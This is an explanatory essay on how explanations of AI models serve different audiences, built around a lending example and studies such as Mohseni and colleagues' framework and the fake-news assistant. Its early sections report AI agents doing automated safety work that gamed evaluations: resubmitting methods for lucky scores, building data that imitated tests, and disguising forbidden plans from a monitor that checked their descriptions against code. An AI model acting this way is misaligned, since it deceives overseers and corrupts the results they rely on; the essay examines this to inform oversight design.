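In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to address all ten failures together without making any of them significantly worse. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. But the score covers only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of test,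 so the figures do not show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

### When the debugger is an AI system

An AI debugger can work with millions of numbers, including patterns that people would miss, whereas an explanation for a human engineer has to fit on a screen and make sense to her. When Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to the wrong models in 2020, many of the explanation maps looked alike, although their pixel rankings were largely unrelated to the right model's. Cardozo's classifier is a simple example of a program that can use such differences. For an AI debugger, a designer should supply the full numerical explanation, together with explanations of comparable sound models if there are any.

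The agent also needs a record of what others have tried. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of what was possible. In a separate comparison, leaving out the survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so these differences could partly be due to chance.

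When an agent makes the repair, the requirement that an explanation point to a changeable cause becomes stricter, because the agent may change whatever improves its score. If the lender tells an agent to reduce the district's attribution to zero, the agent could do so by deleting the flag and retraining. But if income and debt took over the flag's effect, applicants from those districts would still suffer from the false defaults. The lender should set a target based on outcomes in the ledger, and keep the attribution as a separate check that the agent does not optimise.

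Agents can also exploit the before-and-after test. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If random variation has a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will on average score about three points above its true level. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan in their descriptions. The researchers reported none of the methods from these attempts, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

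People need an explanation of the repair itself. In Chen and colleagues' system, each agent had to describe its method, data and reasons before it received any results, and could not revise the description afterwards. A second monitor compared the description with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This prevents an agent from making up a reason to fit the results, but a person still has to judge whether the reason is good.

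That judgement may be the weakest point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much research on making AI systems safe involves tasks that lack clear criteria and are hard for people to check. Even agents that do not intend to deceive could then produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The loan repair is easier to check because the ledger exists independently of the model and the agent. An agent repairing the lender's model should submit the records it wants to change, the ledger entry for each, and its prediction of the new district weight. The engineer can then check a random sample of the entries before letting the agent retrain the model.

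## Where the goals overlap and where they conflict

The same faulty ledger entries matter to the engineer, the analyst and loan applicant A. The engineer checks them before a repair, the analyst judges the model by them, and the lender refused A because of them. But a list of corrected entries would mean little to A, and the analyst would first want to know which groups of borrowers the corrections affect.

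Mohseni and colleagues name two overlaps of this kind among their eight design goals. Algorithmic transparency, model visualisation and model interpretability all aim at understanding a model, and visualisation and debugging both involve inspecting its failures. (When they describe the second overlap, they number visualisation as the sixth goal, but it is the fifth in their own list.)

### Understanding the model

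| | AI novice: transparency | Data expert: visualisation | AI expert: interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the lender refuse me? | For which applicants does district matter most? | What has the network learned about district? |
| Content and detail | The deciding inputs of one case, in euros | Patterns across thousands of cases, with access to single ones | Exact attributions, internal features and the settings of the method |
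| Building method | Interviews with applicants, drafts and prototypes | Task analysis with analysts, then linked charts | New algorithms, with proofs where possible |
| Test of success | A correctly predicts the decision on a changed application | The analyst correctly answers questions about groups | The method recovers the workings of a model that is already known |

All three audiences can use the same computation. If the lender calculates how much each of the three inputs contributed to the result for 1,000 applications, it has a table of 3,000 numbers. A's letter uses one row of three numbers. The analyst's chart summarises the district column, and the engineer runs her tests on the whole table.

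Passing one test of success does not mean passing another, though. A might understand a letter even if its reasons are wrong, and a method might recover a known model exactly but produce output that A cannot read. A's letter and the analyst's chart also share any mistakes in the table they are based on. If both give debt as the main reason, their agreement is no evidence that debt was the reason, because both come from the same calculation.

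### Inspecting failures

| | Data expert: visualisation | AI expert: debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which borrowers does the model get wrong, and can I still use it? | What caused these errors, and which change would remove them? |
| Content and detail | Error rates by group, their margins of error, and single cases | Training records, labels, weights and training settings |
| Building method | Charts designed with analysts around their own cases | Methods that trace outputs to records, tested on planted faults |
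| Test of success | The analyst finds the affected group and chooses a better model or cut-off | Errors fall on new borrowers after the repair |

The analyst can stop once she knows that the model is unreliable for self-employed borrowers in flagged districts, because she can send those applications to a colleague for a manual decision. The engineer still has to find the cause. She most needs the analyst to give her a list of the affected borrowers, so that she can look up their training records. A chart that lets the analyst select a group and export the case numbers would serve both of them. If the chart displayed only percentages, the engineer would have to reconstruct the group herself.

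### Tools that cross the groups

ActiVis is a visual tool for people who build models. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2018) developed it at Facebook in design sessions with more than 15 researchers and engineers. It displays a network's architecture as a graph and shows how strongly neurons respond to single cases and to user-defined groups of cases. An engineer at the lender could select the flagged borrowers whom the network misclassified and see whether some neurons respond more to them than to other borrowers. Mohseni and colleagues classify ActiVis under model debugging, although its linked charts and expert case studies are typical of visual analytics.

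The more recent *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to language models. It lets users explore the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a model's internal activity. The paper uses Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each layer. That makes about 426,000 features, far too many for a researcher to read through.

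The user types a concept, such as "plant", and the program compares it with short descriptions that another language model has written for the features. It then ranks the layers by how well their features match. The user picks a layer, explores a map on which features with similar descriptions are close together, and opens a feature to see which texts activate it.

Another plot helps the user check the description by ranking sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match the description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. One text strongly activated a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics" but matched the description poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature therefore responded partly to the word itself. The user then changed the feature's strength while the model continued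 a sentence about a garden. The continuation included more plants at higher strength and moved away from them at lower strength.

Twelve computer science students tried the system for 40 minutes after 20 minutes of training. On average, they rated its parts, workflow and ease of use between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. All of them already knew something about sparse autoencoders, and nobody used a rival tool for comparison. The published results are ratings and comments, which show that the students liked the system but not that they identified features more accurately or faster with it. Visual analytics contributes a way to move from an overview to a single case and to test a label against behaviour. The credit analyst could use that design for groups of borrowers, but she would have no use for the features.

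Explanatory debugging lets people without AI training correct a model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested it with a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The program showed which words led to each prediction, and users could change how much a word counted.

Suppose a positive score means hockey and a negative one baseball. A message about a baseball team contains "Toronto", with a weight of +1.5 because most earlier messages about Toronto concerned hockey, and "inning", with a weight of −1.0. The total is +0.5, so the classifier wrongly files the message under hockey. The user sees that "Toronto" caused the mistake and lowers its weight to +0.3. The total becomes −0.7, and other baseball messages from Toronto now also have a better chance of ending up in the right folder.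 In an ordinary system, the user could only relabel the message, and it might take many such corrections before the weight changed enough. (These weights are invented.)

In the experiment, the approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly as people using a traditional system. An explanation can therefore serve both transparency and repair. Mohseni and colleagues list the study under transparency for novices and under both goals for data experts, but not under debugging, which they reserve for AI experts.

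This success depends on the user wanting accurate predictions and recognising a wrong one. Someone sorting their own mail meets both conditions. A wants a loan, so the lender could not let A set the weight for debt. Neither A nor the lender knows yet whether A would repay, so neither can tell whether the prediction is wrong. A can safely contribute evidence, such as proof that a default on file never happened.

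### Bias in the loan model

Mohseni and colleagues list bias mitigation as a goal for novices in their survey, but they note that it overlaps with the AI expert's search for bias in training data and that the two can share techniques. Bias mitigation also matters to the analyst. To see what all three can share, suppose the lender runs a month's 1,000 applications through the original loan model, then runs them again with every district flag set to 0. The counts are invented.

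| | 200 applicants in flagged districts | 800 applicants elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 70 (35%) | 560 (70%) |
| Approved with the flag set to 0 | 110 (55%) | 560 (70%) |

A is one of the 40 people whose result changes. This gives A grounds to contest the refusal, since income and debt alone would have been good enough, and shows that the refusal was not an isolated case. A does not need the whole table, but could use a two-sentence summary: "The lender would have approved your application from another district. The same was true of 39 other applicants that month."

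The analyst wants to know how large the gap between the groups is and what causes it. The approval rates differ by 35 percentage points, of which 20 come from the flag and 15 from differences in income and debt. She would then break the figures down, for instance by type of employment.

*FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) is a visual analytics system that Mohseni and colleagues cite as an example of how data experts can inspect a model for bias. It helps analysts understand bias in decisions based on rankings, measure it, diagnose its source and mitigate it. It covers different notions of fairness, and the analyst has to choose between them.

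Suppose the lender can fund only 100 loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. If 20% of all applicants but only 8% of the top 100 live in flagged districts, the ranking is unequal between groups. It is also unequal between individuals, because A's colleague, who has the same income and debt, ranks far above A. Reserving 20 of the 100 loans for applicants from flagged districts would correct the group's share, but A would still score 0.9 below the colleague and might not get a loan. A display that showed only the group's share would make the problem look solved.

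The data expert's and the AI expert's goals conflict here because the engineer needs a cause she can change, while the analyst can fix the decisions without fixing the model. The engineer's repair moved the flag's weight from −0.9 to −0.1, which raised every score in a flagged district by 0.8. If the analyst had instead lowered the cut-off for those districts from 0 to −0.8, the lender would have made the same decisions, and A's old score of −0.5 would have been enough.

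Both solutions pass the analyst's test equally well, but the lower cut-off fails the engineer's. The model would still give A an approval probability of 0.38 instead of 0.57, which matters if the lender also uses that probability to set interest rates. The false defaults would also remain in the data, and the next model would learn from them again. The lower cut-off is still useful as a temporary measure, since the analyst can introduce it in a day while the engineer checks the records.

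A can't learn from either solution whether the district should count at all. The survey mentions a study by Binns and colleagues on explanations of loan decisions and car insurance rates, which measured how just people thought the decisions were. Such a study can show whether a letter seems fair to applicants, but the lender needs the group comparison and the ledger to find out whether the decision was fair.

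### Simplicity against fidelity

The goals can also conflict within a single explanation. Mohseni and colleagues built a fake-news detector that highlighted the words behind each prediction. They filtered out words with very low attribution scores to keep the display simple for novices, and they describe this as a trade-off between clarity and faithfulness.

How much the filter hides depends on how the scores are distributed. In a hypothetical article, one word contributes 0.3 to the prediction, another contributes 0.2, and 25 others contribute 0.02 each. The 25 small contributions add up to 0.5, as much as the two large ones together. If a filter removes every word below 0.05, the reader sees only two words and may conclude that they determined the prediction, although they account for half of the total. An engineer using the same display might look for a fault in those two words.

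One solution is to show the two words and add the line "25 other words together counted as much as these two." The reader still sees a short explanation, and the engineer can open the full list. This works whenever the omitted part has a simple summary. It would not work if the 25 words mattered only in certain combinations, because the total would not show those combinations.

Testing a display on its readers may not reveal what it leaves out. According to the survey, Lage and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. A team that chose the version readers were most satisfied with would therefore tend to remove detail, whether or not it was important.

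### Persuasion against accuracy

The survey also describes a study by Curran and colleagues in which participants saw three types of explanation for an image recognition task. All three came from the same model, but how much participants trusted their correctness depended on how clear and understandable they were. People can therefore trust a clear explanation more than the underlying evidence justifies.

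Companies can exploit this. Mohseni and colleagues discuss work by Chromik and colleagues on "dark patterns" in explanations, which are wording or interface choices that deceive users for someone else's benefit. The lender could deceive users without saying anything false by putting the district on a page that few people open.

A persuasive letter may also harm the lender. The engineer began looking for the fault because customers in flagged districts complained about false defaults. If the letter had satisfied them, they might never have checked their files, and the lender would have lost its first sign that the records were wrong. A drop in complaints after a redesign may therefore mean that customers are missing errors. To check, the team can put known errors into test files and see whether readers of the new letter still notice them.

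### Disclosure, privacy and gaming

Giving one person a more detailed explanation may reveal something about another person. Suppose the lender answers A's question about similar cases by showing an earlier applicant with an income of €33,200, debts of €15,600 and an address in the same district. A might recognise the applicant as a neighbour. The lender could describe a typical refused applicant instead, but then A would not see a real case.

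Privacy awareness, the survey's goal of letting people see which of their data a system uses, also means something different to each audience. A novice wants to know that the model used their address, and to check the default records on file for errors. The analyst has to protect other people's data while she compares groups. If one of her charts shows that the model was wrong about one of the two self-employed dentists in a district, anyone who knows the dentists learns something about their finances. She can hide groups of fewer than ten people, but this also hides any fault that affects only a group that small.

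The engineer faces a harder version of this problem because her test for a proxy requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which many of them would prefer the lender not to have. Bias mitigation therefore conflicts with privacy. The lender could let an outside auditor hold the sensitive data and return only the test results. This protects applicants better than copying the data into the lender's system, but they still have to trust the auditor.

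Lenders also worry, as Tomsett and colleagues noted, that applicants who understand a model will game it. A simple model gives itself away quickly. If the lender reported exact scores, four well-chosen applications would reveal the entire loan formula:

| Income | Debt | District flag | Score | What the score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | The constant is 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | Income adds 0.8 |
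| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | Debt subtracts 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | The flag subtracts 0.9 |

Even without scores, A's letter shows the relative weights of debt and income. It states that A needs either €2,500 less debt or €5,000 more income, so a euro of debt counts as much as two euros of income.

Whether this knowledge does any harm depends on what applicants can do with it. If A pays off €2,500, A becomes a safer borrower, which the lender should welcome. But A could also improve the score without reducing the risk, by moving the debt into a relative's name for a week or applying from a parent's address. The lender can verify debts and addresses, which also protects it from applicants who guess the rules. Secrecy makes more sense in fraud detection, where the person asking for an explanation may be a thief testing stolen cards. A bank could give its fraud analysts every attribution but tell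 the cardholder only which payment it blocked and how to confirm it.

### Rewriting the evidence for each audience

If the audiences need different accounts of the same evidence, a language model could write them. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built XstrAI, a system that does this for patients, clinicians and data scientists. They trained one model to predict diabetes and another to predict strokes, and calculated SHAP values for the predictions.

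The system stores each prediction, its SHAP values and the limits on what a text may claim in a fixed file used for every audience. Three language-model agents then produce each audience's version. One plans what to emphasise for the reader, a second writes the text, and a third checks it against the file and can send it back. In one case, the checker found that a draft for patients listed high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had lowered the score. The process stops after two revisions, even if the checker still finds problems.

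Musicco and colleagues tested fidelity on 208 cases by measuring whether the texts gave the right feature values, direction of each feature's effect and order of importance. The table shows the scores when a separate language model extracted these claims from the texts. A score of 1 means full agreement with the file. The last row shows a simpler system that used a single prompt naming the audience.

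| System and reader | Values | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt, patient | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |

The rewriting preserved nearly everything for the two professional audiences but lost a great deal for patients, some of it on purpose. XstrAI leaves out the numbers for patients and puts features they can change, such as body mass index, ahead of those they cannot, such as age. The lower score for direction can't be justified in the same way, because patients need to know whether a factor raised or lowered their predicted risk. The score alone does not separate wrong statements from vague ones. A simpler, rule-based program gave both patient versions low scores for direction (0.376 and 0.337), probably because it missed effects described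 in everyday language, so the size of the gap between the two systems is uncertain.

Changing the order would be a serious problem in A's case, where the true order of importance is district, debt, income. A system that put changeable features first would write about debt and income and mention the district last, if at all. This would help A apply again but hide the best grounds for contesting the refusal. Which feature should come first depends on what the reader wants to do, and knowing that the reader is a "patient" or an "applicant" is not enough to determine that.

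Musicco and colleagues also had three other language models rank the texts from 14 system versions for each audience. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients, but third for data scientists, behind two single-prompt versions that included more numbers. Persuasion and accuracy conflicted again in the patient rankings, this time with language models as the readers. Those rankings imply that XstrAI's text would beat the single-prompt text in the table about 84% of the time, even though the single-prompt text scored higher on all three measures of fidelity.

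The evidence from people is much more limited. Five people from each audience rated six texts written for that audience, with people who had no medical or technical training standing in for patients. On a five-point scale, average agreement that they had understood the factors behind the prediction was 4.2 for patients, 3.9 for data scientists and 4.7 for clinicians. These ratings measure only perceived understanding, since nobody had to say which factor mattered most or whether it raised the risk. Nobody compared the texts with another system's either. Clinicians also rated their increase in trust at 4.1, although the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time and the stroke model 77%.

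Truss and colleagues had a larger sample of 128 participants, who rated their understanding and trust higher when charts came with generated text. A language model used a picture of each chart and background information about the task to write one explanation for non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers alike. The study therefore supports adding text to a chart, but it did not test whether different audiences need different texts. An earlier trial with 63 people and an older language model produced similar gains of 0.43 points for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

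Participants again rated their own trust and understanding, using statements such as "I understand how the model works". Most of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may have given people only an illusion of understanding.

Some of the texts also went beyond interpreting the chart, because the instructions asked the language model to include relevant improvements in accuracy. In the scenario with a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Perceived understanding rose most in this scenario, by 0.53 points. Good news about a system's performance could raise trust even if the reader learned nothing about the chart, so a fairer comparison would give the same background facts to people who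 see only the chart.

Truss and colleagues chose their instructions by comparing the generated texts with explanations written by experts. This is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but it does not measure fidelity. They point out that errors can enter at two stages, when the chart represents the model and when the text represents the chart. If each stage identified the most important factor correctly in 90% of cases, and the errors were independent, the text would be right about the model in roughly 81% of cases. The fidelity scores for XstrAI cover only the second stage, because they compare the text with the SHAP values, not with the prediction model.

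A lender that wants to use such a system can at least make the second stage easy to check. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) proposes a framework that records the source, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation, so that a reviewer can trace the claims a recipient reads to their evidence. For A's refusal, three versions of a claim could refer to the same record, which compares A with an applicant who has average income and debt in an unflagged district.

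| Reader | Claim | What a program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Your district counted against you more than your debts did. | Both effects are negative, and 0.9 is larger than 0.6 |
| Analyst | District lowered the score by 0.9 and debt by 0.6. | Both numbers match the record |
| Engineer | District contributed −0.9 relative to the reference applicant. | The number and the reference match the record |

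This check would catch a reversed direction, but not a letter that left out the district. The lender would need another rule requiring every version to include the largest contribution. Zhong presents the framework without testing it on readers, and cautions that tracing a claim this way does not show that the explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it. If the −0.9 in the record came from a faulty attribution method, all three versions would pass the check and still be wrong.

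## Building and testing one system across the three fields

A faulty attribution in the shared record would spoil A's letter, the analyst's chart and the engineer's tests, so the lender should check the attribution before it spends weeks testing the letter on readers. Mohseni and colleagues include this order of work in their framework for teams with people from all three fields.

The framework has three nested layers, similar to Munzner's model for visualisation tools. The outer layer covers the goals of the whole system, the middle layer the interface, and the inner layer the model and its explanation method. Each layer includes both design and testing. The team designs from the outside in, because the goals determine what the interface must show, and the interface determines what the algorithm must supply. It then tests from the inside out.

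Seven guidelines describe the steps. The survey numbers them layer by layer, so a team would not use them in numerical order.

| Order of use | Layer | Step | Number in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Outer | Set the system's goals | 1 |
| Second | Outer | Decide what to explain | 2 |
| Third | Middle | Decide how to explain it | 4 |
| Fourth | Inner | Choose the model and the explanation method | 6 |
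| Fifth | Inner | Test the model and the fidelity of its explanations | 7 |
| Sixth | Middle | Test whether people understand the explanations and find them useful | 5 |
| Seventh | Outer | Test whether the system meets its goals | 3 |

At the start, the team writes down what each layer must achieve. After the last test, it compares the results with those requirements and decides whether to stop or begin another round. It can also repeat design and testing within one layer, for instance by trying several versions of a chart.

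### A fake-news assistant, from goals to algorithm

Mohseni and colleagues illustrate the framework with an assistant that helps ordinary readers recognise fake news. Eight university researchers with backgrounds in HCI, visualisation and AI worked on it for a year.

They began with the goals of improving readers' reliance on the assistant and their mental model of it. They expected readers to trust an assistant that explained each prediction, and hoped readers would notice and report the model's weaknesses. These aims can conflict, because a reader who finds many weaknesses should rely on the assistant less. Appropriate reliance would have been a safer goal than more reliance. The survey warns against choosing goals without considering the users and the algorithm's limits, and against aiming too high.

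To decide what to explain, the team read research on how algorithms detect rumours and hoaxes and how people use news feeds. Possible explanations included important keywords, supporting evidence and the credibility of sources. The interface designers then discussed with the machine learning designers which of these the available models could supply. Without this discussion, a team may promise users an explanation that no method can produce. The researchers chose to answer "why" questions by showing how much the headline, related articles and their sources contributed to each prediction.

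The researchers sketched several interfaces, turned the best three into mock-ups, and observed and interviewed a small number of people using them. In the final version, a reader sees a headline with a list of related articles and can click to open the assistant's prediction. The assistant colours keywords by their weight, shows each article's importance as a bar, and compares the influence of the source, text and headline in a round chart. It also lists the three most important sentences of an article.

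Mohseni describes the algorithm in his dissertation. The team trained four models on 4,638 labelled headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and 30,599 related articles from Google searches. Each article received the label of its headline, so an article exposing a fake story could itself be labelled fake. The average of the four models' predictions was correct for 73.65% of the test stories. One model alone reached 76.04%, but the researchers wanted several models to study different types of explanation.

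That choice makes fidelity harder to achieve. The keyword colours in the headline come from a model that takes only headlines as input. Suppose this model gives a story a 0.4 probability of being fake, and the other three each give it 0.8. The average is 0.7, so the assistant predicts "fake", but the coloured keywords explain the output of a model that rated the story as probably true. In practice, the team had to resolve contradictory explanations from different models before showing them to readers.

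### Testing from the inside out

The inner test checks whether the model has learned something sensible and whether the explanations are faithful to it. The researchers read a selection of explanations after each round of design. They found mislabelled examples and unrelated articles in the training data, searched for more, and removed them, after which the model's performance improved.

This was useful debugging, but reading explanations is a weak test of their fidelity. The experiments with randomised networks showed that an explanation can look sensible and have little to do with what a model learned. The survey's account of this step includes no computed fidelity test.

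For the middle layer, the team ran small studies in which each person tried several designs, and later asked experts for reviews. Keywords with low scores bothered readers, so the team filtered them out of the display. Mohseni and colleagues advise testing single parts of the interface at this stage. A team that measured only overall trust could not tell whether the keywords, the bars or the accuracy of the predictions had influenced people.

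The outer tests then exposed a fault in the inner layer. When the researchers analysed users' mental models, they found that the training data contained unequal numbers of fake and true stories, and that the model was usually more confident when it predicted "fake". If 70% of a training set is fake, a model that learns nothing else from it will give every story a 0.7 probability of being fake. An overall accuracy figure would not show this bias, but a reader who repeatedly predicts the assistant's answers may notice it.

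### Why an unfaithful explanation invalidates the user tests

Suppose the lender's network refused A because of the district and would refuse A at any level of debt. A faulty explanation method attributes the refusal to debt instead, so A's letter gives €12,500 as the debt at which the lender would approve the loan. When the team shows the letter to 100 people and asks whether the lender would approve A at that level, 90 answer yes.

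If the team marks the answers against the letter, 90 people are right and the interface seems to work very well. If it runs the changed application through the network, the network refuses A again, so only the ten people who misread or doubted the letter are right. Wording the letter more clearly would raise the first score and lower the second.

The outer tests fail too. Readers may rate the letter as trustworthy because it is clear and specific, and A may repay €2,500 for nothing. Marking answers against the network shows that something is wrong, but not where. The interface designers might rewrite a clear letter several times before anyone checks the explanation method. Mohseni and colleagues therefore put the fidelity test before any test with users.

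### What the experiments found

Mohseni recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He excluded 19 who rushed or barely used the interface, which left 201. Each participant went through a queue of stories, half of them true, and had to share 12 that seemed true. They could skip a story or report it as fake, and never learned which stories were true. For the last four stories, they guessed the assistant's prediction before seeing it.

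One group had no assistant, and a second saw predictions with the model's confidence. Three other groups saw these plus explanations. One of them saw only keywords, another saw only articles and sources, and the third saw all the explanations.

Of the stories that people shared without an assistant, 68.4% were true. With predictions and all the explanations, the share was 75.05%, or about 9.0 of 12 stories instead of 8.2. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). People with all the explanations did not do significantly better than people who saw only predictions, so the experiment does not show that the explanations contributed to the improvement. Without the predictions-only group, Mohseni could easily have credited the explanations with the whole gain.

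A stricter comparison would add a group with placebic explanations, a baseline that Eiband and colleagues proposed.

The following results concern the four groups with an assistant.

| What people saw | Correct guesses of the assistant's prediction | Accuracy people attributed to it | Predictions they agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | Between 54.65% and 62.20% | 53.05% | About 70% |
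| With keywords | 54.65% | 45.55% | 51% |
| With articles and sources | Between 54.65% and 62.20% | 58.70% | About 70% |
| With everything | 62.20% | 50.38% | About 70% |

No type of explanation helped people guess the assistant's predictions significantly better than seeing predictions alone did. Keywords made the task slower, and people who saw them agreed with the assistant much less often than every other group did (p < 0.001).

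Mohseni suggests that this loss of trust may be appropriate, because the keywords showed people that the model's logic was poor. The agreement rate alone cannot establish whether it was appropriate. For example, an assistant might be right about 74 of 100 stories, roughly the accuracy of the four models together, and a reader might agree with 51 of its predictions. If all 51 are right, the reader has also rejected all 26 wrong predictions and judged 77 stories correctly. If the reader agreed with 51 at random, the total is only about 50. Mohseni's comparison of the stories people shared did not include the keyword group, so it cannot show which kind of reader was more typical.

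In written comments, 63.5% of the keyword group mentioned that keywords affected the assistant's predictions, compared with 17.9% of those who saw predictions alone. But the keyword group's guesses were no better. Someone can know that a model relies on certain words without knowing which words make it predict "fake". One participant reported feeling that they understood the assistant but then getting only about one of the four guesses right.

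People who guessed the assistant's predictions better also tended to share more true stories (a correlation of 0.305). Mohseni attributes this to their ability to recognise when the model was likely to fail. But careful participants may simply do better at both tasks, and the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in what people shared.

These experiments measured trust at the end of a session of about half an hour, but trust can change with experience. In another study of a fake-news detector, Mohseni and his co-workers found that users' trust developed in several patterns, and that explanations affected those patterns. The survey also describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people's first impressions of an activity-recognition system influenced both their performance and their confidence that they understood the system. A lender testing a new tool should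 therefore vary the order of the cases, so that an early run of good or bad predictions does not decide the result.

### How far one case supports the framework

The fake-news project shows that following the framework's steps can produce unwelcome results. The researchers expected explanations to increase trust, but their tests did not confirm this. The case study cannot show that the framework improved the assistant, because no similar team built one without it. The same researchers wrote the framework, ran the project and used its lessons to write the guidelines. The dissertation adds two examples, but both are analyses of existing systems.

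Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that the framework needs more cases and gives little detail at each step. It includes a fidelity test but sets no minimum score. If an explanation method identifies the right deciding factor for 85% of refusals, the lender has to decide whether that is good enough to send letters. The researchers suggest filling such gaps with more specialised guidance, such as an existing set of 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, which would help with the middle layer.

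### Choosing a measure that fits the goal

The survey sorts the measures researchers use into five kinds. The table matches them to the eight design goals, largely following how Mohseni and colleagues classify published studies.

| Measure | Common methods | Goals it can test | False success it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental model | People describe the system, or predict its outputs and failures | Algorithmic transparency, bias mitigation, privacy awareness | People correctly repeat an explanation that is wrong |
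| Satisfaction | Ratings, interviews, expert case studies | None alone, but it helps a team choose between drafts | People like a text that tells them nothing |
| Trust and reliance | Ratings, estimates of accuracy, how often people follow advice | User trust and reliance | People accept more advice, including wrong advice |
| Task performance | Success rate, time taken, accuracy of the model after changes | Model visualisation, tuning and selection, debugging | Predictions cause the gain, and explanations get the credit |
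| Computational measures | Tests of fidelity and consistency | Model interpretability | The explanation is accurate, but its readers cannot use it |

Some goals need more than one kind of test. The analyst's chart should lead to better decisions and be faithful to the model, so the lender needs a task test for the decisions and a computed test for faithfulness. Case studies are common for data experts and AI experts, and often report whether people want to keep using a tool. This indicates satisfaction, but doesn't show whether the tool helped them choose a better model.

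A team can also choose the right kind of measure and apply it badly. Suppose the lender tests transparency by asking people to predict the model's decisions on 20 applications, 16 of which the model refuses. Someone who always answers "refused" scores 80% without having learned anything about the model.

Ten pairs of applications would make a better test. Both tests measure people's mental models, but only this one shows whether they know about the district. The two applications in each pair have the same income and debt, but only one has a flagged address, and that applicant is refused the loan while the other gets it. Someone who ignores the district gives the same answer for both and scores 50%, while someone who has understood its role scores 100%.

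Mohseni and colleagues find that researchers sometimes use one measure for several goals. They recommend separate scales for the parts of a broad concept, for example by asking separately whether an explanation was understandable, useful and detailed enough. They also suggest starting with small studies and interviews, which reveal why people misunderstand something, and moving to larger studies with numerical measures once the design is stable.

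### Whether research follows such a procedure

Of the 617 machine learning papers on explanations that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 77% presented a new method, 56% claimed to test fidelity and 11% included a user study. They also found that 17% proposed a new way of measuring explanations and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

These figures suggest that many researchers work on the inner layer and few continue outwards. Since only 11% of the papers included a user study, at most 11% can have tested both fidelity and the effect on people. The 56% figure also means that 44% did not claim even the inner test. A single paper need not cover every layer. A new attribution method can be valuable before anyone has designed an interface for it, provided that its creators do not claim that it helps users.

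The counts are uncertain because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers, barely more than one for each of the 20 yes-or-no questions it answered about every paper. The measured agreement was 88%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if none had one. It probably makes fewer mistakes on this question, because papers with participants usually describe them plainly, but the 11% is still only a rough estimate.

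The language model also recorded what papers claimed, so the 56% includes poor fidelity tests along with good ones. The main sample leaves out HCI venues, where user studies are more common. A further check covered explainability papers from two 2025 conferences, and about 19% of the computer vision papers and 20% of the language processing papers included user studies. The imbalance is therefore better established for machine learning research than for explainable AI as a whole.

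In the accompanying survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, respondents reported whether and how they had checked that these methods' explanations were correct. They could choose several answers: 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative measure and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked, and five of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations. Comparison with expert knowledge carries a similar risk, since an explanation can fit what experts believe about lending and still misdescribe the model.

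When choosing a method, 18 of the 34 cited easy implementation or good documentation, and only ten cited rigorous research. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Thirteen struggled to fit the method into their existing work.

Even so, 26 of the 34 reported that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Self-selection may have raised that number, and about 71% of the respondents worked at universities, so the survey provides little evidence about ordinary practice in companies.

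### The dispute over what should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should give definitions and evaluation priority over new methods. They answer three objections.

The foundations Moshkovitz and colleagues have in mind are broader than theorems about existing methods. A clear goal and a test for reaching it would apply to methods that nobody has invented yet, and would help researchers decide which current ones to discard. They would therefore be useful even if, as some researchers might argue, current methods are too flawed to build foundations on and it would be better to drop them and explore.

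A more practical objection is that new methods bring useful results quickly, while foundations could take years. The answer is that shared principles prevent wasted effort in the long run. This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how much time they would save, and an engineer who has a faulty model this week may reasonably prefer an imperfect method to none.

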